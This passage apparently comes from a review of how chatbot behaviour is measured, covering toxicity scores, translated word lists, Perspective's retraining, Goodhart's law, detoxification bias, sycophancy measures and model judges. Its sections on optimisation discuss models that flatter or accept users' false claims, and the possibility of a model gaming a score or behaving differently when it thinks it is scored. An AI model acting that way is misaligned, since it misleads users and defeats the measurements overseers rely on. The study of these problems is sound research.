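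Apologies were associated with more hostility within conversations but less across models. Zeng and colleagues' word list flagged the user's next message as hostile after 3.16 per cent of apologies, compared with 1.66 per cent of other replies. With the moderation labels, the odds of hostility were 2.19 times as high after an apology, once the researchers had adjusted for factors such as reply length. Models that apologised more often, however, tended to receive less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47 (margin of error from −0.74 to −0.08).

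The two results are compatible, as these invented figures show:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that contain an apology | 10% | 2% |
| Hostile messages after an apology | 2% | 6% |
| Hostile messages after other replies | 1% | 3% |
| Hostile messages after all replies | 1.1% | 3.1% |

With either model, hostility is twice as common after an apology as after a reply without one. Model P apologises five times as often as model Q but receives about a third as much hostility, because its users are less hostile whether it apologises or not.

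Within a conversation, an apology often means that something has already gone wrong. When Zeng and colleagues also adjusted for hostility in the user's previous message, the odds ratio fell from 2.19 to 1.64. They suggest that, across models, frequent apologies are a sign of more thorough training, which attracts calmer users and frustrates them less. The evidence that it attracts calmer users is weak, because apology rates barely correlated with hostility in opening messages (0.05).

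The *ecological fallacy* is drawing conclusions about individual conversations from differences between groups. Inferring differences between groups from patterns within conversations is just as unsafe. For example, a developer who noticed that hostility often follows apologies might add "I apologise" to a risk score. The most apologetic models would then get higher risk scores, even though they tended to receive less hostility.

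### Differences between languages

Translating a lexicon can also change what its scores mean. In *Translating the Grievance Dictionary* (2025), van der Vegt, Kleinberg and colleagues produced Dutch, German and Italian versions of an English word list for analysing threatening and violent texts. Google Translate supplied a first draft of 5,513 terms in 22 categories, and native speakers corrected it. The researchers then calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when words from the same category tend to occur in the same texts.

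| Category | English | Dutch | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Threat | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Loneliness | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Fixation | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Range for all 22 categories | 0.12 to 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.27 | −0.01 to 0.14 |

Low values are normal for word lists, because writers don't repeat themselves the way questionnaire items repeat similar questions. But the Italian values were low enough that van der Vegt and colleagues urged caution with the fixation, frustration, jealousy and loneliness categories.

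The short Italian texts could have lowered alpha even if the translation is sound. The Italian tweets and Reddit posts average about 30 words, whereas the texts in the two Dutch collections average about 250 and 1,400 words. Two words from the same category are unlikely to appear together in a 30-word post.

Similar alpha values would not have proved invariance either. After the researchers reduced words to their stems, the German list had about a quarter more entries than the English one, so German texts might contain more matches even if they are no more threatening than English ones.

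A more direct test is to score the same text in two languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) did this in *Toxic Bias*, using Perspective to score German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English translations. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Machine translation could have softened some insults, but Italian tweets translated with the same software kept almost the same scores. The median change was 0.006 for Italian and 0.085 for German.

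A platform that used a fixed threshold for removing posts would remove about four times as many of these tweets in German as in English translation. Nogara and colleagues ruled out letters such as ä and ö as the cause. They found that the ten most frequent scores made up over 10 per cent of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. Scores in other languages were spread much more smoothly, so they suspect a fault in the model.

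A chatbot with many German-speaking users could therefore look more toxic than an identical one with English-speaking users. A single correction for all non-English languages wouldn't solve this, because Perspective scored one abusive Hindi word far below its English equivalent.

### Changes in how people write

Users' language can also change when they write with AI. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), three language models polished texts by people whose traits, such as age, personality and politics, the researchers knew. Classifiers trained on the original texts then tried to predict the traits from the polished ones. Their F1 scores fell by about six percentage points on average, although the texts' meaning had hardly changed. For personality, F1 fell from 0.658 to 0.602, where guessing would score 0.514.

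The polishing also skewed the predictions. For example, the classifiers more often labeled the writers as older or as Democrats. A risk score might similarly rise or fall for everyone who uses a writing assistant.

Polishing barely changed some word cues. For example, the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.190 before polishing and 0.199 after it. Other cues weakened, such as the difference between men and women in the use of negative emotion words, which shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. Sourati and colleagues also count the link between extraversion and pronouns as lost. Its correlation was no longer statistically significant after polishing, but it had fallen only slightly, from 0.064 to 0.055.

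People's unassisted speech may be changing too. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words that language models tend to overuse, including "delve" and "surpass", became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms did not. However, "crucial" and "realm" became rarer, and the study can't show that chatbots caused the change. Still, anyone who compares a model's vocabulary with human usage needs to give the dates of the human texts.

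### Perspective's retraining and closure

Scores can also change when the texts stay the same, as they did for RealToxicityPrompts. Its makers used the openings of about 100,000 web sentences, about 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the collection with a later version of Perspective.

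| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Openings labelled toxic (above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the openings | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

These counts give a fall of 46 per cent in toxic openings, not the 49 per cent that Pozzobon and colleagues report.

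The retraining also affected HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranked 37 language models on toxicity, among other things. Each model completed the same 1,000 prompts, and HELM kept the Perspective scores from when the model was added, so models added at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective.

In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs. The share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 models, but this caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the furthest, from 35th place to 23rd (the least toxic model is first), as its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1 per cent.

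The newer version of Perspective may well have been more accurate, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that the model needed updates because slurs and coded language change. The problem is comparing scores across versions. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic that was only a few months old. Its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent with no change to the text. A new method that scored 30 per cent on the newer version would have looked better than UDDIA's published result despite being worse.

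Until now, researchers could correct such comparisons by rescoring the old texts. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to verify published scores or add a model released in 2027 to an old ranking.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can score the same texts with a replacement for Perspective and estimate how the two sets of scores correspond. The conversion would be approximate and might not hold for replies from newer models that write in a different style.

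A published word list is safer in this respect, because anyone can keep a copy and run it again years later. The list will slowly go out of date, but the analyst decides when to change it. Analysts don't have this control over a classifier that a company runs on its own servers. Hartmann and colleagues note that the name of OpenAI's moderation service ends in "latest", and that OpenAI may change the model behind it.

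### What a fair comparison requires

To compare single replies, the analyst needs to give every model the same prompts in the same language. For whole conversations, the best method is to assign users to models at random without telling them which one they have. A fixed script of user messages is cheaper, but its later messages may not make sense after a model's replies.

Using the same prompts doesn't make a and b equal, so the analyst also needs a human-labelled sample from each model. Readers who don't know which model wrote a reply would rate how flattering it is. The analyst would then compare the two models' word scores on replies with the same rating. In the example, replies with a true level of 0.3 would average 0.35 from model A and 0.20 from model B, which would show that a or b differs between the models. Subtracting each model's a from its average score and dividing by its b would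 then recover the true averages of 0.1 and 0.3. This works only if the models' styles don't sway the readers' ratings.

If the score produces flags, the analyst should calculate precision and recall separately for each model. An estimate of how common the behaviour is then follows:

true rate = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 10% | 10% |
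| Precision | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Estimated true rate | 5% | 20% |

The score flags the same share of replies from these two invented models, but model D flatters four times as often. Precision and recall pooled across both models would hide this difference. The analyst can estimate recall only if the labelled samples include unflagged replies.

Comparing results from different dates requires *linking items*. In educational testing, these are questions that appear in two versions of an exam. For a risk score, they would be a fixed set of texts that the analyst rescores each time. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks such as HELM. If the fixed texts' scores have changed when a new model is added, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore all the earlier models. Models that can't be rescored should be removed or labeled as outdated. Pozzobon and colleagues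 also ask researchers to publish the models' outputs and the date of scoring.

An analyst can prevent most changes in scoring by fixing the word list's terms, matching rules, weights and software under one version number. But linking items and version numbers show only that the scoring has stayed the same. A new model might express the same behaviour in different words, so each new model, and each major update to an old one, needs its own labelled sample.

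## What happens when models are optimised against the score

Keeping the word list and software unchanged keeps the scoring the same, but a developer who wants a lower score will change the model. Composite scores usually measure both the behaviour of interest and surface style, so optimising for a lower score tends to change whichever is easier to change, which is often the style.

Suppose a sycophancy score gives equal weight to praise ("What a brilliant question!") and deference ("You're absolutely right"), and the developer trains the model to stop praising users.

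| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Praise phrases (weight 0.5) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Deference phrases (weight 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total score | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| False claims the model agrees with | 30 in 100 | 30 in 100 |

Suppose a developer trains a model to lower its score, and the model learns to drop compliments. Its total halves, but it accepts as many false claims as before. The model can drop a compliment without changing the rest of its reply, but to reject a false claim it has to check the claim and contradict the user. The score may have been a good guide before the training, if the versions that praised users most also gave in to them most, but the training has removed that correlation.

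### Four ways to put pressure on a score

Training directly on the score is the most obvious way to optimise against it, but three other practices can have a similar effect:

- The developer rewards the model for low-scoring replies, so each round of training makes low-scoring wording more likely.
- The developer trains several versions without using the score, then releases the one that scores lowest.
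- The developer gives the model standing instructions that ban certain phrases, such as compliments at the start of a reply.
- The developer scores the training texts and removes those with high scores, so the model seldom encounters that kind of language.

None of these requires the model to have information about the score or a goal of lowering it. When the developer only picks the lowest-scoring version, the score affects which model users get but doesn't change how any model behaves.

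A low score and unchanged behaviour are therefore not enough to show that a model is deliberately gaming the score. Researchers would also have to show that the model had information about what the score counts, and that it changed its wording on identical requests only when it had reason to think someone was scoring it. Even then, it might only be following what it took to be an instruction. The evidence would be stronger if the model kept up the behaviour the score was meant to detect, despite clear instructions not to, and hid only the signs of it.

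*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses the possibility that a model trained against an automatic measure of quality will actively manipulate that measure. The models in its experiments were too weak to do this, but the paper considers it entirely plausible that later systems will be capable of it.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about targets for the money supply, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

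That wording doesn't explain why the measure fails or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, three of which can operate without anyone trying to cheat.

The simplest is selection on a noisy measure, which they call *regressional* Goodhart:

measure = goal + noise

Suppose a developer compares many versions of a model, and real differences in behaviour and random noise contribute equally to the variance of their scores. If both are normally distributed, a version that scores 0.10 below average is probably only about 0.05 better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this gap between measured and real improvement as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

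Choosing the model with the best score can do harm if the score's errors are sometimes very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law, but if very large errors are more common than equally large real improvements, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the best-scoring options. For example, a version that refuses nearly every request would get an excellent sycophancy score because refusals contain little praise. A developer choosing from thousands of versions is more likely to find and release such a model than one choosing from five.

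*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the measure outside the range where anyone has tested it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, researchers might validate a risk score on replies that mostly score between 0.2 and 0.8. If training then brings the average down to 0.01, the validation provides little evidence of what the remaining differences in score mean.

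In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes a sign of the goal without affecting the goal itself. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades doesn't improve their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Training a model to write longer answers would not make them more informative. Similarly, if compliments are only a sign of a model's readiness to please, banning them would not reduce that readiness.

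Scoring more conversations reduces noise, and labelling new replies shows whether the score still works at the low end. Neither shows in advance whether a sign causes the behaviour. To find that out, the developer has to remove the sign and measure the behaviour separately.

### The detoxification studies of 2021

Researchers saw several of these effects when they tried to make language models less toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, worked with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. They tried three methods:

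- They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a limit. The strictest limit, 0.05, left 22 per cent of the documents.
- They generated up to four continuations of each text and used a separate toxicity classifier to choose an acceptable one.
- They used another classifier to steer the model's internal state away from toxic language as it wrote.

The automatic test was RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

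| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

People also judged the output less toxic, so in this case optimising against an imperfect score did produce a real improvement. At least three raters read each of 300 continuations per setting, and their average toxicity ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's.

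Human ratings and Perspective scores diverged at the top of the scale. After strong detoxification, Perspective scored some continuations above 0.75, but people considered most of these harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30.2 per cent of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

The methods may still have worked despite this. Suppose a classifier flags 100 toxic texts and 20 harmless ones, so 83 per cent of its flags are right. If detoxification removes 95 of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, only 5 of the remaining 25 flags are right, or 20 per cent. The method has removed nearly all the toxic texts, but most of those still flagged are harmless. Welbl and colleagues therefore doubted whether lowering the scores further would make the text less toxic to human readers.

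Detoxification also made the models worse at predicting text. The model with the strictest training filter predicted ordinary web text about as poorly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its prediction error rose by 7 per cent on the least toxic documents and by 34 per cent on the most toxic. Training filters also worsened prediction more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

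*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The paper measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. One detoxification method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

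Stronger detoxification widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English and on White-aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. With one method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting was extreme, but at ordinary settings crowd workers still rated the detoxified models' continuations as less relevant, fluent and consistent in style when the prompt was in African-American English.

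Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mislabel it as toxic, and many toxic comments name the minorities they target. A classifier trained on these labels associates the dialect and the identity terms with toxicity, and a model optimised against the classifier learns to avoid them.

The automatic scores also exaggerated a difference between dialects. When Welbl and colleagues' filtered model was prompted with tweets, it produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 for 22 per cent of tweets in African-American English and 14 per cent of tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters found similarly low levels of toxicity for both dialects, although they read only 100 continuations for each.

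### One tool to filter, label and grade

Welbl and colleagues filtered their model's outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective would not be used both to select the text and to grade it. But they filtered the training data with Perspective because it matched the automatic test most closely. The separate classifier was not fully independent either, since it was trained on comments from a dataset by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective.

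Hartmann and colleagues found this kind of circularity throughout toxicity research. Their review includes 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data. Other researchers used its scores as training labels, then evaluated the resulting models with Perspective or with benchmarks labelled with it.

Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high scores to harmless stories about gay couples. A developer who filters with it removes many such stories from the training data, and the model learns to write them badly or not at all. When the developer then grades the model with Perspective, the model produces few such stories to flag, so the error that damaged the model also improves its grade. A person who asked the model for a speech for a gay wedding would be more likely to notice the problem.

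Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a measuring instrument must be independent of what it evaluates. Their evidence for the full loop comes from reviewing how researchers used Perspective, and they acknowledge that they have not measured how much the loop amplifies errors. The detoxification studies support one part of the loop, since they show a classifier's biases passing into a model.

### Does less flattery mean less agreement with false claims?

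The example at the start of this section assumed that a model could stop praising users and still accept their false claims. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these two behaviours can be separated inside a model. The test used sums and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew, and had users assert either the right answer or a wrong one.

For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations on examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average on examples without it. This gave them a direction they could add to the activations while the model was answering. Adding the praise direction increased praise and left agreement with false claims almost unchanged. Adding the direction for agreement with false claims increased that agreement, with little effect on praise. The pattern held in a 30-billion-parameter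 Qwen model and in two smaller models.

This is good evidence that a model can give more praise without agreeing with more false claims. The evidence that removing praise would leave false agreement in place is less direct. The researchers had selected questions the model could answer, so it accepted almost no false claims to begin with, and the main test could not show a decrease. Adding a direction to a model's activations is also more precise than ordinary training, which may change several behaviours at once.

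Broader instructions seem to increase flattery and one-sidedness together. When Conlon and Schwardmann told a chatbot to be more sycophantic, it became more one-sided, and it became more flattering in all 30 of their decision tasks. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Rehani and colleagues found correlations of between 0.27 and 0.62 among the three facets of their sycophancy scale. Some of that correlation arose because the researchers had told some chatbots both to agree and to flatter.

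Google's Gemini got opposite results on two sycophancy tests, which suggests that a model with a low score for one kind of sycophancy may not have a low score for another. Rankings of different models aren't conclusive evidence, but a developer can't assume that reducing flattery will also reduce false agreement, especially if the training or instructions target only flattering words.

Removing only the flattery could make the remaining agreement more persuasive. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study of attitudes to self-driving cars in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI. Participants' attitudes to the cars hardly changed, so this is weak evidence of harm, but greater trust in a chatbot that endorses false claims may not be an improvement.

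Reducing praise also raises the question of how much praise is right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, treat praise as excessive only when it goes beyond what the user's contribution deserves:

excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

A better contribution warrants more praise, but the same contribution warrants less when the user is expected to be more able. Warm congratulations for a simple sum may suit a five-year-old but would be excessive for an engineer. On labelled replies, this measure ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a GPT-5.4 judge.

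Excess praise depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9 per cent of replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3 per cent of those about chemistry. A developer who optimised and tested a model on chemistry questions could easily miss most of the excess praise.

Even on this more careful measure, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by praising nobody, because the formula never penalises too little praise. Optimising hard against the measure could therefore deprive the five-year-old of deserved encouragement. To prevent that, the developer would need a second measure that counts missing praise.

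Publicity can also make markers less reliable. Once people hear that "delve" is a sign of AI writing, they have a reason to delete it from chatbot-written text, and developers have a reason to train it out. "Delve" could also become less common because newer models use other words instead. In any of these cases, the decline would not show that people were using chatbots less, or that the chatbots had changed in a way that matters to users.

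### Telling the chatbot its user's DelusionScore

Shimgekar and colleagues used a risk score to change a chatbot's behaviour during a conversation. Before each reply, they gave the chatbot the DelusionScore of the simulated user's latest message and told it to respond "accordingly". They did not retrain the chatbot or explicitly tell it to lower the score.

DelusionScore, which had been rising in these conversations, now fell. The table shows the average change per turn.

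| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen | +0.020 | −0.017 |

In one example, a simulated user suspected that a website's moderators were secretly talking about them. Without the score, the chatbot called this alarming and asked for other signs that the moderators were watching. With the score, its reply was clearly safer. It said it could not confirm what the moderators intended and offered to explain how moderation works or help the user find support.

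The fall in the score is weaker evidence because the same classifier produced the warning and measured the result. DelusionScore comes from a classifier trained to tell Reddit communities apart, so changing the subject could lower it. A user who accepts the offer and asks how to appeal against a ban may score low while still being convinced that the plot is real.

Shimgekar and colleagues ran one check that didn't rely on the classifier. Two people labelled 100 conversations according to whether delusion-related language decreased. Their labels matched the presence or absence of the intervention 88 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.775. This suggests that human readers could also see the change in language.

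It is unclear whether the score itself caused the improvement. The added instruction contained the words "delusion score", which alone might have made the chatbot careful. The researchers could test this by giving some chatbots a random score and others a general warning that the user may hold delusional beliefs. If both groups did as well as the chatbots given the real score, the real score would add no benefit.

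An independent outcome would have to be measured in real people, because a simulated user has no beliefs. Researchers could ask participants Morrin's questions about certainty before and after a conversation, and clinicians who don't know which chatbot each participant used could assess the participants' symptoms weeks later. Such a study could distinguish people who have become less convinced of a belief from people who have only stopped mentioning it. It might also show that cautious replies drive some users away from the chatbot, which could be good or bad for them. Shimgekar and colleagues caution that a lower score means less delusion-related language, but not necessarily weaker delusions or a safe conversation.

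### When lowering the score is worthwhile

Sometimes the wording itself is the problem. A chatbot that stops using slurs has improved for the people who would have read them, even if its other faults remain, and Welbl and colleagues' human ratings support this. Excessive praise may also be worth removing for its own sake. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite psychological research linking it to lower resilience after failure and to self-worth that depends on success. Developers can fairly take credit for such changes if they describe them as changes in wording.

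A developer who also wants to know whether behaviour has improved should keep a separate measure out of training. In the sycophancy example, people could check whether the model accepts a set of false claims it has never seen. If the word score falls by half and the rate of false agreement stays at 30 per cent, the developer knows training has changed only the wording.

The separate measure will stay informative for longer, but not indefinitely. Each time the developer uses it to decide which version to release, the developer selects for versions that score well on it, so it's best to use it rarely and replace the test questions from time to time.

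A published word list is harder to keep out of training, since any developer can train against it. A secret list would stay valid longer, but outsiders couldn't inspect its terms. An evaluator could compromise by publishing each list after replacing it.

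## Where word counts remain useful beside classifiers and model judges

Most of these problems arise because analysts read a word count as a measure of risk or harm. They can also use the same count for more modest purposes that require much weaker claims.

The weakest claim a word count can support is that a phrase has become more or less common. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to stop opening its replies with "Great question". Counting the phrase before and after the change shows whether the instruction worked, without anyone having to decide whether the phrase is sycophantic. A lower count doesn't show that the chatbot flatters users less, because the chatbot may now write "What a thoughtful point" instead.

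A word list can help an analyst choose texts to read, as Vidler and Middleweek did, if the matching texts contain the target more often than texts picked at random. Even a poor list can meet this condition. Only 11.5 per cent of the matches for Zeng and colleagues' profanity terms were correct, but if 2 per cent of all messages were hostile to the chatbot, an analyst would find hostility nearly six times as often in the matches as in a random sample. The analyst would see examples of hostility that involves swearing, but could not tell from them how common hostility is or what it looks like without swearing.

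Screening is more demanding. A quick word-list search discards most of the texts, and a person or a model judge examines the rest. The word list therefore needs high recall, meaning that it must rarely discard a text that contains the target.

Screening with word counts saves the most money when there is a lot of text. In *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a model judge made roughly 6,300 decisions per chatbot, typically at an estimated cost of 31 to 39 dollars, or about 0.6 cents a decision. At that price, checking a million replies for one behaviour would cost about 6,000 dollars, while a word count would cost almost nothing.

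### A word list against model-based methods

*DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2025) compared a word list with several model-based methods. The test replies came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of chatbot replies that people have labelled for safety, and about half were risky. The word list flagged any reply that contained a listed term. An entailment classifier, an older kind of language model, estimated whether the reply fitted a label such as "manipulative". A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, was given both the user's message and the reply, and scored the reply using a written guide. Each table cell gives precision, then recall.

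| Risk | Word list | Entailment classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.86, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.93 | 0.81, 0.82 |
| Mental manipulation | 1.00, 0.14 | 0.53, 0.98 | 0.68, 1.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.90, 0.25 | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.71, 0.99 |
| Insults | 0.91, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.75, 0.91 |
| Psychological harm | 0.92, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.92 | 0.65, 1.00 |

The word list was usually right when it flagged a reply, but it missed at least half of the risky replies in every category. Luo and Laban designed it for precision, leaving out ambiguous words such as "secretly" and "propaganda" and adding telling phrases such as "if you really loved me". The privacy list had the lowest precision, perhaps because it includes "phishing" and "data breach", which also appear in sensible advice about avoiding them.

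The comparison isn't quite fair. The published accuracy figures imply that between about 45 and 57 per cent of the word list's test replies were risky, compared with 50 per cent for the judge, so the two methods must have been tested on different samples. This difference in the share of risky replies is far too small to explain the gap in recall. Luo and Laban also refined the lists by reading examples from the same collection, so the lists may perform worse elsewhere.

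On F1, the judge wins in all five categories (0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.25 to 0.63 for the word list). But a test set that is half risky hides the judge's main weakness. For psychological harm, the judge flagged every harmful reply and also about 54 per cent of the safe ones. The word list flagged a third of the harmful replies and about 3 per cent of the safe ones. If only 100 of 10,000 replies were harmful, the same rates would give these results:

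| | Word list | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 33 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 290 | about 5,350 |
| Precision | 10% | 1.8% |

The judge would probably do better than this in practice, because ordinary chat is likely to be easier to recognise as safe than the safe replies in a collection built to study harm. Still, a team that can read only a few hundred replies might reasonably prefer the word list, if it accepts missing two thirds of the harmful replies.

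More elaborate judging helped only a little. When a second call to GPT-4o-mini reviewed the first one's score and reasoning, F1 for privacy rose from 0.816 to 0.879, with smaller gains elsewhere. Luo and Laban also had two models debate whether a reply was risky before a third decided. The debate method caught nearly every risky reply but flagged far too many safe ones. With Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, its precision for psychological harm was 0.516, just above the 0.5 that flagging every reply would have given.

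### The Microsoft detectors

Akpinar and colleagues tested how well four detectors find eight risk factors, rather than harm itself, in the same human-labelled chatbot replies. Each figure is an average over the eight risk factors, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 100% |
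| Neural network | 0.796 | 0.709 | 0.708 | 100% |
| Model judge | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.860 | 0.761 | 0.791 | 73% |

The cascade works as follows:

1. An OpenAI model converts the reply into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
2. Eight linear models, one for each behaviour, turn those numbers into eight probabilities.
3. If a probability is below that behaviour's threshold, which Akpinar and colleagues set low enough to catch most real cases, the cascade records that the behaviour is absent.
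4. Otherwise, a model judge reads the reply with a definition of the behaviour and votes three times.
5. The cascade flags the behaviour if at least two of the three votes are positive.

The first stage of the cascade uses embeddings. An embedding model can place "Don't go yet" and "I'd be lonely without you" close together because their meanings are related, even though they share no words. The cascade's results are therefore not evidence that a word list could do the screening. The judge receives only the replies that the first stage passes on, so a cascade that began with Luo and Laban's discrimination list could not have a recall above 0.25. It would be safer to send a reply to the judge if either the list or the linear model flags it. Adding the list in this way could only increase the number of replies the judge receives, though it would require some extra calls.

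The cascade's lead over the judge is small, and the test set has few examples of the rarer behaviours. All four detectors were weakest on claims of emotion, with F1 between 0.526 and 0.576. The linear model was trained on 373,873 labels that the same judging procedure had given to synthetic conversations, so it isn't independent of the judge and may have learned the judge's mistakes.

The cascade sends a smaller share of decisions to the judge when the behaviours are rare. Akpinar and colleagues ran the detectors on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Checking each reply for eight behaviours takes 80,528 decisions, and the first stage passed about 2,300 of them to the judge, a reduction of 97.1 per cent. The published flag rates for WildChat are 1.5 per cent of replies for the cascade and 0.4 per cent for the judge alone. These look wrong,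 because the cascade can keep a flag only if the judge agrees, so it shouldn't flag more replies than the judge alone. The two figures may have been swapped, but the 97.1 per cent reduction doesn't depend on them.

On real Replika conversations, precision fell from 86.0 to 76.3 per cent for the cascade and from 76.3 to 38.1 per cent for the linear model. The Replika estimates are rough because they are based on only 100 hand-checked flags. Role-play, which the training data did not include, probably caused much of the drop.

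Role-play may also have caused errors in the model judge's labels, since the judge flagged more than a quarter of the Replika replies as claims to have a body. A judge that treats stage directions as literal claims can repeat this error across thousands of replies.

### How much the judge's instructions matter

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which combines a model judge with instructions and a threshold. The researchers collected replies to all the prompts from 13 open models and had every scorer mark every reply.

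The scorers differed enormously on the same replies. This table shows the share of replies to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions, that each scorer counted as unsafe:

| Scorer | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer does so only if the answer gives specific harmful details. A developer could therefore truthfully report either 97 or 12 per cent, depending on the scorer used.

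Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation of 0.155, compared with 0.099). This was true of only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks under every combination of scorer and prompts, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine places.

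Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. Different benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84. For privacy, the average correlation was only 0.29, compared with 0.69 between privacy and other harms within the same benchmark. By Campbell and Fiske's test, the privacy scores reflected the benchmark more than privacy. Political campaigning and hate had the same problem. A developer who replaces a word list with a model judge for one of these categories may only be replacing one questionable measure with another.

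Older tools also still have some influence on newer ones. HarmEval used Perspective to select its prompts, keeping those scoring above 0.7, and the scorers disagreed most about the replies to these prompts.

### SIM-VAIL and its clinicians

Several newer tests score whole conversations, and researchers have checked the scores against people's judgements. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), published in Nature Medicine, presents SIM-VAIL, in which one language model plays a vulnerable user and another judges the chatbot's replies. The 30 simulated users combine five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. Each user talked to nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to 10 turns. The judge scored them on 13 dimensions, including an overall rating of concerning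 behaviour from 1 to 10.

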